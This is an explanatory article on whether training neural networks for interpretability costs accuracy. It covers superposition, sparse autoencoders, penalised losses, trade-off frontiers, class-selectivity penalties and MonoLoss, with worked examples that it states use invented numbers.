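# The accuracy cost of training neural networks to be interpretable, and how to judge whether it is worth paying

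## What it means to train for interpretability, and what can be lost

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons (the weights) to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network does its task worse. Ordinary training rewards only the output, so the activations in between are usually hard for a person to understand. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. Most study networks after training, but some change the training itself to make the network easier to understand, which can make it worse at its task.

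Suppose a team must choose between two image classifiers trained on the same photographs. The ordinary one labels 80.3% of the test images correctly. The other, trained with an extra term in its objective that rewards easily understood neurons, labels 79.8% correctly, and many of its neurons each seem to respond to one recognisable thing, such as wheels or fur. The half-point gap might be the usual variation between training runs, and the neurons might seem easy to understand only because the team happened to inspect the clearest ones. The second classifier may also have discarded information that the test didn't require but a later user will need.

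### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but more generally a feature is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to encode words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen", so gender behaves like a direction.

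Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so someone who sees one fire learns very little. If each neuron were monosemantic, responding to only one concept, neurons would be the natural units to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper also describes a neuron in the team's own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

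One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present in most inputs, but when they were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, it stored additional ones by letting their directions interfere.

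The simplest such arrangement, which their toy networks did learn, puts two features on one axis in opposite directions. Suppose the first feature writes +1 on the axis and the second writes −1. If only the first is present, reading the axis gives 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and a ReLU (an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) corrects the second reading to 0. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear together in only one in ten thousand, which is a small loss in exchange for an extra feature.

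### Reading a trained network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers train it on the activations of the base model, the network that performs the task, and it rewrites each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which unit i is active, zero for most units on any given input. The training loss adds the squared error of this approximation to an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 units. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (the fragments into which a language model divides text) in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. The neuron whose activity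 most resembled it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

L0 is the average number of SAE units active on an input. If the SAE typically uses 20 of its 4,096 units to rebuild a token's activations, L0 is 20. A low L0 means a person has fewer units to examine, but the rebuilt activations are generally less accurate.

A linear probe is a narrower test of whether a particular piece of information can still be recovered from a network's activations. The researcher freezes the network's weights and trains a linear classifier on its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies that used probes to test whether a layer's activations revealed syntactic categories or sentence length. For the two image classifiers, the team might collect activations on photographs marked "indoors" or "outdoors" and fit a probe to each network. If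 the probe reaches 95% on new photographs with the ordinary classifier and 80% with the readable one, the interpretability training has made the indoor-outdoor distinction harder to recover, a loss that the half-point drop in accuracy did not reveal. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information.

A probe sometimes also serves as the network's classifier. A network that has learned its features from unlabelled data has no classifier of its own, so researchers fit a linear one on top. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) notes that this often performs competitively with fully supervised training. In that setting, a drop in the probe's accuracy is a drop in task performance.

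### The penalised loss

Most methods that train for interpretability minimise some version of

L = L_task + λ·L_interp

L_task is the ordinary loss. L_interp is an interpretability objective that is high when the internal features are hard to understand by some chosen measure. For example, *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a term that falls as the images activating a given neuron become more alike. The penalty weight λ sets how much L_interp counts relative to L_task.

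Take three networks that training might arrive at, with invented numbers:

| Network | L_task | L_interp | L at λ = 0 | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 3.20 |
| Moderate | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 2.32 |
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2.20 |

When λ is 0, the plain network has the lowest total loss. A λ of 0.1 is enough to give the moderate network the lowest total, since its task loss is 0.02 higher than the plain network's but its L_interp is much lower. When λ is 3, the strict network has the lowest total, even though its task loss is 0.18 higher than the moderate network's and its L_interp is only 0.10 lower.

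The direction of these changes is not an accident of the numbers. Let T₁ and I₁ be the task and interpretability losses of the best network at weight λ₁, and T₂ and I₂ those of the best network at a larger weight λ₂. Since each is the best at its own weight,

T₁ + λ₁I₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁I₂ and T₂ + λ₂I₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂I₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(I₂ − I₁) ≤ 0, so I₂ is no larger than I₁, and the first inequality then implies that T₂ is no smaller than T₁. Increasing λ therefore can't improve the task loss on the training data if training finds the true minimum. In practice, training isn't guaranteed to find that minimum, and accuracy on new data can improve as λ increases.

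The value of λ means little without the scale of L_interp. If one group defines L_interp on a scale ten times larger than another group's, its λ of 0.01 has the same effect as the other's 0.1. Networks trained with "a small penalty weight" in two papers may therefore have been under very different pressure to be interpretable.

A network trained with an interpretability penalty can also remain hard to read if this improves its task performance enough to outweigh the penalty. A hard constraint rules this out. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) separates soft qualities, which are desirable but can be sacrificed for accuracy, from hard ones, which the model must have. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts both into one problem: minimise the average loss plus a weighted interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint. Researchers can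 turn a constraint into a penalty to make the optimisation easier, but, as *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out, this encourages the property without guaranteeing it.

Forcing most weights to zero is a hard constraint. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest language models. This rule has no λ, but the researcher still has to choose how many weights to keep, and that choice serves the same purpose.

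### Three different costs

The task cost is how much the interpretability objective lowers the base model's performance. To measure it, you need a second base model trained the same way but without the objective. In the opening example, the task cost is half a percentage point, if the gap is real.

An SAE's reconstruction cost is the error introduced when its approximation replaces the base model's real activations. Researchers often express it as R², the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. They may also run the base model on the approximated activations and measure how much its loss rises. That increase is easy to mistake for a task cost because it is in the same units. But if the base model was frozen while the SAE trained, its task cost is exactly zero, however poor the SAE, because users get the same outputs as before. The error affects whoever relies on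 the SAE to explain those outputs. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, treat this error as a general weakness of tools applied after training, which approximate the model's computation. In the designs they call intrinsic, the interpretable parts help produce the output, so any error they introduce reaches the user.

Training a more interpretable model can also take more compute, and sometimes running it does too. The increase can be large even when the model's accuracy is acceptable. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) gives an example from learning theory in which finding a simple logical formula that explains the data is intractable, but finding a longer, less readable one is not.

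Extra compute can make up for accuracy lost by making a model interpretable, so a claim of "no loss of accuracy" can be true but misleading. Suppose a laboratory reports that its interpretable classifier matches the ordinary one at 80.3%, but the interpretable one trained for five times as long. With the same training budget, the ordinary classifier might have reached 81.5%, so the accuracy loss at equal compute would be 1.2 points. Weight-sparse transformers are a real and much more extreme case. Gao, Rajaram and their co-authors compared a sparse model with a dense one of similar pretraining loss, and found that the parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. Matching the loss is a fair way to isolate the gain in interpretability, but it prevents the comparison from showing any loss in task performance. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to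 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability.

A drop in accuracy is easiest to confuse with a drop in reconstruction quality when the same formula is used in training for both. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues add the same penalty when fine-tuning classifiers and when training SAEs on frozen image encoders, so the "base loss" in their equation is a task loss in one experiment and a reconstruction loss in the other. With the penalty, one classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, rose from 80.34% to 80.93%, while one SAE's reconstruction R² fell from 0.786 to 0.781. These were separate experiments, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the penalty left the SAE's reconstruction intact, and the lower R² doesn't reflect a loss of accuracy in any classifier.

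### The trade-off frontier

We can plot each trained model as a dot, with task loss on the vertical axis (lower is better) and a feature-quality score on the horizontal axis (further right is better). An ordinary network sits at the lower left, accurate but hard to read. Retraining it with a slightly larger λ each time typically produces dots further to the right. Their loss may stay nearly level at first, then rise faster as each further gain in readability reduces accuracy more.

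The trade-off frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on one axis without losing on the other. For any dot above the frontier, some other model is at least as readable and more accurate. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes the basic problem as finding the best-performing model at a given level of interpretability. On this plot, that means picking an interpretability score and taking the lowest dot at or to the right of it. An older example is choosing the best regression that uses only five variables.

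The team with the two classifiers needs to know whether the readable one lies on the frontier. If it does, nobody knows how to get the same readability while losing less than half a point of accuracy. If it lies above the frontier, because someone chose λ badly or stopped training early, a better-tuned run could recover some of the accuracy without making the model less readable. The team can't tell from two points and would have to train models at several values of λ.

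Even a full sweep of λ can miss part of the frontier. A fourth network added to the table above, with a task loss of 0.65 and an interpretability loss of 0.56, would be on the frontier because none of the other three beats it on both losses. But no λ would give it the lowest total loss. Any weight high enough to put it ahead of the moderate network also puts the strict one ahead of it. A hard requirement that L_interp be at most 0.57 would select it. Penalties find only the points where the frontier curves towards low values of both losses, while constraints can also find points where it curves away.

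The frontier can also move. Gao, Rajaram and their co-authors plotted it for their language models, measuring interpretability by the size of the parts responsible for each task. Making a model sparser at a fixed size moved it along the frontier, which shrank the parts but worsened the loss, while making the models larger improved the whole frontier.

The vertical axis is fairly uncontroversial, but the horizontal one depends on how one defines "easy to understand". *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) rates how monosemantic individual neurons are, and a large human study supported the score's match with people's perception. Gao, Rajaram and their co-authors count connections instead, which they call only a proxy for interpretability. A model on the frontier under one score may be well above it under the other. Neither axis shows compute, so a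 frontier drawn from models with very different training budgets can hide how much extra compute a method needs.

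## Why interpretability might cost accuracy, and when it need not

The simplest argument for a cost uses no facts about neural networks. The fastest left-handed runner in a town can't be faster than the town's fastest runner, because the left-hander is also one of the town's runners. Similarly, let H be the set of all networks that training could produce, and let H_I be the subset that people would find interpretable. Then

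min L_task over H ≤ min L_task over H_I

because every network in H_I is also in H. Requiring interpretability can leave the best achievable task loss unchanged or make it worse, but can't improve it.

The inequality doesn't give the size of the cost, which is zero if one of the best networks in H is already interpretable. As with the earlier result about λ, training may not find the best networks, and accuracy on new data can behave differently from the training loss. If a team makes the interpretable network larger to compensate, it is no longer in H, so the inequality doesn't apply.

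### Calculating the price for simple models

Researchers can calculate exactly how much accuracy some simple models lose by being interpretable. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas and colleagues start from the idea that people read a model one piece at a time, so a model is easier to understand if it has few pieces and its partial versions make sense. One of their examples predicts a child's age from rescaled height and weight. The most accurate formula, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, has a mean squared error of 0.25. Someone who reads the height term first has a partial formula with an error of 1.13, while starting with the weight term gives an error of 4.74, because that term alone predicts that heavier children are younger.

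Suppose the modeller instead chooses the best one-term formula, then adds the best second term without changing the first. The error is 0.42 after one step and 0.39 after two. On this dataset, this kind of interpretability raises the final error from 0.25 to 0.39 because it requires a good first step.

Bertsimas and colleagues apply the method to linear regression and small decision trees, where they can find the optimum with integer programming. They warn that this may not scale to larger problems. For a deep network, a researcher knows only the best ordinary network and the best interpretable network found so far. Either might be far from optimal, so the measured difference in accuracy can be too large or too small.

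### Many models with nearly equal accuracy

Some researchers deny that making a model interpretable has to reduce its accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, by Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, cites a 2018 paper in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives examples of interpretable models with state-of-the-art accuracy, including some where choosing an interpretable model improved performance. These examples show that interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy, though it may still do so in other cases.

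A more general argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best. If the set contains an interpretable model, choosing it raises the loss by at most ε. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise says that a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

A larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain an interpretable model. If one model in a thousand is interpretable and the interpretable ones are scattered at random, a set of 10 models probably contains none, while a set of 10,000 contains about ten. Semenova and Rudin proposed a way to identify problems that have simple, accurate models. Dziugaite and her co-authors regard this work as evidence against a general trade-off.

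The argument is harder to apply to deep networks. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has an enormous number of equally accurate versions, all equally hard to read. These versions make the Rashomon set huge without making it more likely to contain an interpretable network. Even if the set does contain one, training still has to find it.

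Much of the evidence in this older debate comes from simpler models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biological and pharmaceutical classification tasks. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, beat the main transparent method by less than five percentage points on average. The paper calls this gap modest, but if it was close to five points, it was almost ten times the gap between the two image classifiers in the opening example.

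### Accuracy on new data

An interpretability constraint can improve accuracy on new data by reducing overfitting, which is when a model learns accidents of its training examples. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy divide a classifier's error on new examples into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set under consideration. The estimation error is the extra error that arises because training sees only a limited sample and so picks a worse classifier than the best one. Restricting the set to interpretable classifiers can't reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error. With invented numbers:

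| Classifiers allowed | Training examples | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| Interpretable only | 1,000 | 9% | 2% | 11% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 8% | 0.2% | 8.2% |
| Interpretable only | 1,000,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 9.1% |

The interpretable classifier is better when data are scarce and worse when they are plentiful.

The standard theory limits the estimation error to roughly √(C/m), ignoring constants, where m is the number of training examples and C measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. One such measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. With a million examples, the limit is 0.1 when C is 10,000 and 0.01 when C is 100. But if the more flexible set contains a nearly perfect classifier, its limit can shrink to about C/m, which is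 also 0.01, so switching to the less flexible set would not lower the limit.

The division into two errors applies to deep networks too, but the limit based on VC dimension usually doesn't help. A large network's VC dimension typically exceeds the number of training examples, which puts the limit above 100%. The analysis also assumes that the training examples don't affect which classifiers count as interpretable. A penalty calculated on the training images breaks this assumption, and Dziugaite and her co-authors leave that case as an open problem.

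The possible gain from a constraint also depends on how much the ordinary network overfits. A constraint has little overfitting to correct in a language model that sees each text only once, but it may have more in an image classifier that sees the same photographs many times. Reduced overfitting might explain why the classifier that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned with a penalty gained 0.59 points on ImageNet, but the gain alone doesn't establish the cause.

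### Why superposition helps a narrow network

Superposition is a reason to expect the best network of a given width won't be interpretable. Elhage and colleagues explain superposition as a tradeoff between the benefit of representing another feature and the resulting interference.

In the earlier example of two features sharing one axis, suppose the features are equally important, and each is present with probability p and, when present, takes a random value between 0 and 1. Without superposition, the network can store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value of the second, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. With superposition, the network makes an error only when both features are present. Its output for each feature is then too low by the smaller of the two values, so the expected squared error is p²/3.

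| Probability that each feature is present | Error without superposition | Error with superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Superposition makes the error four times larger when both features are always present, but preventing it makes the error about a hundred times larger when each feature is present 1% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, but this raised the loss. In effect, the penalty made the networks drop features below an importance threshold. The researchers expect a large increase in loss for language models with a fixed number of neurons, because many of the features these models represent are extremely rare. For example, language models represent information about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come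 up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also gives a reason why a small reduction in superposition might barely raise the loss. If training has found the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, the loss curve is flat at that point. If the loss rises with the square of the reduction, removing a tenth of the superposition raises it only a hundredth as much as removing all of it. This would explain a trade-off frontier that starts out nearly level. The paper offers this as an expectation and didn't test it on large models. Its toy networks also switched abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension, so the range of reductions that barely raise the loss may end suddenly.

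The loss of accuracy could also be smaller if the limit is on compute instead of the number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only some of them on each input, so neurons that handle German needn't run on French text. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same compute, so more features can have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition would no longer be optimal if a model used compute only for active neurons, although they acknowledge that this ideal is probably unreachable.

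### Reaching a different minimum

Imperfect training can increase the accuracy lost to interpretability. In the logical-formula example from *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, a short formula such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)" is hard to find. An efficient algorithm can instead find a long list of three-way "or" conditions that must all hold. With 100 input variables, there are 8 million possible conditions. The short formula is just as accurate as the long list, so the loss of accuracy comes entirely from the difficulty of finding the short formula.

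Imperfect training can also make it possible to gain interpretability without losing accuracy. Neural network training usually stops at one of many local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Networks at two different minima can have the same loss, yet one can be easier to interpret. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) found this in small networks trained on artificial data.

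Their main task uses 512 features, each present in 1 of every 64 inputs on average, so about eight are present at a time. A fixed random projection compresses them into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer, usually of 1,024 neurons, is trained to recover the original 512. Because the researchers created the features, they could check what each neuron responded to. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response across all features.

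Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a number added to a neuron's input before the ReLU, so a negative one keeps the neuron inactive unless its input is strong enough. This helps because weak signals for a feature are often interference from other features. In one trained network, a monosemantic neuron produced no output until its feature reached a strength of about 0.4.

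Jermyn and colleagues used this finding to train more monosemantic networks. They started the biases at around −1, low enough that no neuron was active and the network couldn't learn. A small decay then pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate and learning started. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks were minima of the ordinary task loss. These networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was comparable to that of networks trained without the intervention. They also did about as well as the best network trained with an L1 penalty on activations, which hurts task performance if it is too strong and leaves more polysemantic neurons if it is too weak.

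Whether the gain came with a higher loss depended on the network's width. With 16 to 128 hidden neurons, the steered and ordinary networks had indistinguishable losses. The steered networks were slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better above 512, when there were more neurons than features. This fits the argument from superposition, since a wide enough layer can give every feature its own neuron.

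But extra neurons require extra compute. Each hidden neuron in this task has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 neurons to 1,024 doubles the number of weights from about 295,000 to 590,000. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers performed better for the same compute.

They also tested two other tasks. In one, the network had to convert one random projection of the features into another, and the results were similar. In the other, it had to recover the absolute values of differences between features. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses on the second task, but negative starting biases weren't enough to produce them reliably. Training also needed a higher learning rate or a slower decay.

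The method has limits even on these toy tasks. With 64 input numbers, the steered networks kept 65 polysemantic neurons, which made a small correction to every output. Monosemantic neurons also became rarer as inputs contained more features, and almost none remained when the average input contained about 128. The steered networks did slightly worse in part of the range where features outnumber neurons, as they may well do in large language models. The results show that training can miss an equally accurate and more interpretable solution, but they don't show that such a solution exists for a large model.

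Monosemantic neurons can also appear without any intervention. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data in 25 clusters, each with a different input property that determined the answer. Some neurons specialised in a single cluster, and these counted as monosemantic if more than half of their activation energy came from that cluster. With the ReLU activation, 16% of active neurons specialised and about two-thirds of those were monosemantic, or about one active neuron in ten. With ReGLU, which multiplies two signals together, about four in ten active neurons were monosemantic.

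Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, such networks can need far fewer examples than methods that learn one shared low-dimensional representation for all clusters. Specialised neurons can therefore help with a task that divides into separate cases. But the proof compares these networks with a different kind of method, so it doesn't show that making a network specialise more would improve its performance.

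### The same inequality for sparse autoencoders

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, apply the argument about restricted sets to SAEs. They use three quantities:

- The rate R is the average number of active units, or L0.
- The distortion D is the mean squared reconstruction error.
- The polysemanticity P measures how far the SAE's dictionary directions are from the true concept directions. A direction that matches one concept exactly contributes 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. P is the average over the dictionary.

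Let R\*(D₀, P₀) be the lowest rate that any SAE can achieve with distortion at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀. By the theorem, lowering P₀ never decreases R\*. The same holds for the lowest achievable distortion at a fixed rate.

Every SAE with polysemanticity of at most 0.1 also has polysemanticity of at most 0.3, so the SAEs that meet the stricter limit are a subset of those that meet the looser one. The lowest rate in the subset can't be below the lowest rate in the full set.

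This theorem proves less than Mencattini and colleagues' claim that monosemanticity is "never a free lunch". The required rate may stay the same, and they acknowledge that the penalty can be zero for some data. The theorem also covers only how well and how efficiently the SAE reconstructs activations, not the base model's accuracy.

They get a definite cost by adding assumptions, including that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent. For a monosemantic SAE, D + R then equals the average number of concepts per input, where D is the distortion (average squared error) and R is the rate (average number of active units). If inputs contain five concepts on average and the SAE has four active units on average, its distortion is 1, because each missing concept adds 1 to the squared error. If a polysemantic SAE achieves the same distortion with three active units, monosemanticity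 requires one extra active unit per input. For this second result, they assume that no monosemantic SAE can match the best polysemantic one at the same rate, then calculate how much higher its rate must be.

Whether such a gap exists depends on which concepts occur together. Suppose an SAE has only two units for three concepts: wheels, roads and fur. It could use one unit for fur and the other either for roads, ignoring wheels, or for "wheels and road together". If both units can be active at once, the combined unit gives a lower error when wheels and roads appear together more often than roads appear without wheels. If the first happens in 6% of inputs and the second in 2%, the combined unit lowers the average squared error by 0.04. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or distortion requires changing the training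 data, because a better optimiser would still produce the combined unit.

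## Penalties added to the training loss

An interpretability penalty must change smoothly as the network's weights change, so that training can lower it step by step. Researchers have built such penalties from image classes, the similarity between images, the errors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the positions of neurons on a grid. Accuracy has risen slightly, stayed level or fallen by half, depending on the penalty, its strength and the layer it applies to.

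### Raising and lowering class selectivity

One common way to interpret an image classifier is to look for class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need them. They gave each neuron a selectivity index,

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

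They averaged the index over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, whose neurons have to be class-selective. The training loss was

L = L_task − α·(average SI)

so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it. This let them move a network in both directions from where ordinary training leaves it.

ResNet18, a small image classifier, labelled 51.57% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet correctly when α was 0, and its average selectivity was 0.35. Setting α to −1 lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was only 0.12, but accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy at α = 0. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and accuracy was only about 25% at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting, so chance differences between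 runs are unlikely to explain these results.

On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, lowering selectivity didn't improve accuracy but did little harm. A ResNet20 could lose more than half of its average selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and losing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2%.

A network penalized for having selective neurons could spread its "dog" signal over several neurons, so that none of them is selective but a weighted sum of them is. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums. In most of the network, these also became less selective as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had removed selectivity there. In the last two convolutional layers, the most selective sums stayed about as selective as before.

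Class selectivity is a narrower property than monosemanticity, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that monosemantic neurons harm accuracy. Suppose a neuron in a CIFAR-10 network responds equally to the fur of cats, deer, dogs and horses, and not at all to the other six classes. It is monosemantic, but its class selectivity index is only 0.5, because its average activation on the nine classes other than cats is a third of its activation on cats. A reward for selectivity would push this neuron to respond to cats alone, and the network would lose a feature that helps it recognise four kinds of animal. This may be why accuracy fell so steeply, although the experiments didn't test this explanation.

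The effect of the penalty also depends on when it starts. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) studied a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on the full ImageNet dataset. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell over the next few. Penalizing selectivity from the start of training significantly reduced the final accuracy, but penalizing it from epoch 5 had little effect. Someone who tested only the first schedule would have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by removing selectivity.

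Ranadive and colleagues also describe follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that rewarding selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors), while discouraging it made them more resistant to naturally occurring distortions. Accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't capture either effect.

### How MonoScore works

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces MonoScore, which measures how similar the images that activate a neuron are to one another. It doesn't use class labels, so a neuron that responds to fur can score well even if it activates on both cats and horses, which are different classes.

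The calculation starts with a frozen image encoder, which turns each image n into an embedding hₙ of length 1. The similarity of two images is sₙₘ = hₙ·hₘ, which is 1 if their embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The neuron's activations are then rescaled so that its lowest activation in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, then

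MonoScore = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. This is an average similarity in which a pair counts heavily only if both images strongly activate the neuron.

Suppose a neuron responds to only three images in a large dataset, with these invented numbers:

| Image | Rescaled activation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| First polar bear | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Second polar bear | 0.5 | (0.96, 0.28) |
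| Plate of food | 0.2 | (0, 1) |

The two bears have a similarity of 0.96 and a weight of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The first bear and the food have a similarity of 0 and a weight of 0.2, and the second bear and the food have a similarity of 0.28 and a weight of 0.1. The MonoScore is therefore (0.48 + 0 + 0.028) / 0.8 = 0.635. It would be 0.96 if the neuron did not respond to the food, and 0.41 if it responded equally to all three images.

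Comparing every pair is slow, since 65,536 images form about 2.1 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a way to get exactly the same score by going through the images once. For each neuron, they keep three running totals:

u = Σ aₙ, v = Σ aₙ², w = Σ aₙhₙ

Squaring a sum produces every pair twice, plus each item multiplied by itself. Since each embedding has length 1,

u² = v + 2 Σ aₙaₘ and |w|² = v + 2 Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ

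where the sums on the right again run over pairs. It follows that

MonoScore = (|w|² − v) / (u² − v).

For the neuron above, u is 1.7, v is 1.29 and w is (1.48, 0.34), so the score is (2.306 − 1.29) / (2.89 − 1.29) = 0.635, as before. On 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

### From a score to a loss

The faster calculation made it practical to use MonoScore during training. At each step, MonoLoss computes every neuron's score on the current batch of images and takes

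L_mono = 1 − (average score of the active neurons).

The training objective adds λ·L_mono to the ordinary loss. In the polar bear example, lowering the neuron's response to the food from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise its score from 0.635 to 0.76, so the penalty favours that change. With batches of 2,048 images, the penalty made each epoch of SAE training about 4% longer, while comparing every pair would have made it more than 160 times longer.

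A neuron counts as active only if it responds to at least two images in the batch, because otherwise there is no pair to compare. L_mono can therefore also fall when a low-scoring neuron stops responding to enough images and drops out of the average. Some units scored zero when Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used large values of λ. At the strongest setting for one image encoder, SigLIP2, nearly 40% of the SAE's units scored zero, even as the best units became more monosemantic.

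### MonoLoss in sparse autoencoders

Most of the experiments applied MonoLoss to sparse autoencoders with 8,192 units, trained on the activations of frozen image encoders, so only the reconstruction of those activations could get worse.

One encoder was CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Adding MonoLoss to a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch, raised the average MonoScore on the Open Images dataset from 0.361 to 0.514 and lowered R² from 0.786 to 0.781. Both changes were larger with a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images, where the same kind of SAE's MonoScore rose from 0.137 to 0.424 and its R² fell from 0.678 to 0.645.

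R² rose slightly in a few of the 24 comparisons. This is compatible with Mencattini and colleagues' theorem, because training may not find the best possible SAE.

Because MonoLoss optimises MonoScore directly, a rise in MonoScore alone is weak evidence of better features. Class purity is a partial check that doesn't use the embeddings. It is the fraction of the images activating a unit that belong to the most common class among them. If a unit responds to 100 images and 72 show goldfish, its purity is 0.72. For the BatchTopK SAE, average purity on ImageNet rose from 0.152 to 0.723 with the supervised ViT and from 0.144 to 0.462 with CLIP. Purity improved for all 12 combinations of encoder and SAE, but it stayed below 0.08 with the oldest type of SAE, which uses an L1 penalty. Purity also shares a weakness with the selectivity index, since a unit for fur would score poorly however consistently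 it responded to fur.

Each SAE result comes from a single random seed, so the smallest differences in R² may be noise. The penalty weights also aren't comparable between types of SAE. For CLIP on Open Images, for example, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used a λ of 0.5 with one type and 0.0005 with another.

A simpler penalty can raise MonoScore without using image similarities. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds one to Top-k SAEs, which keep the k largest activations for each image and set the rest to zero. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the discarded activations. The penalty is their sum, so training with it tends to reduce a unit's weak responses to images that it doesn't help to reconstruct.

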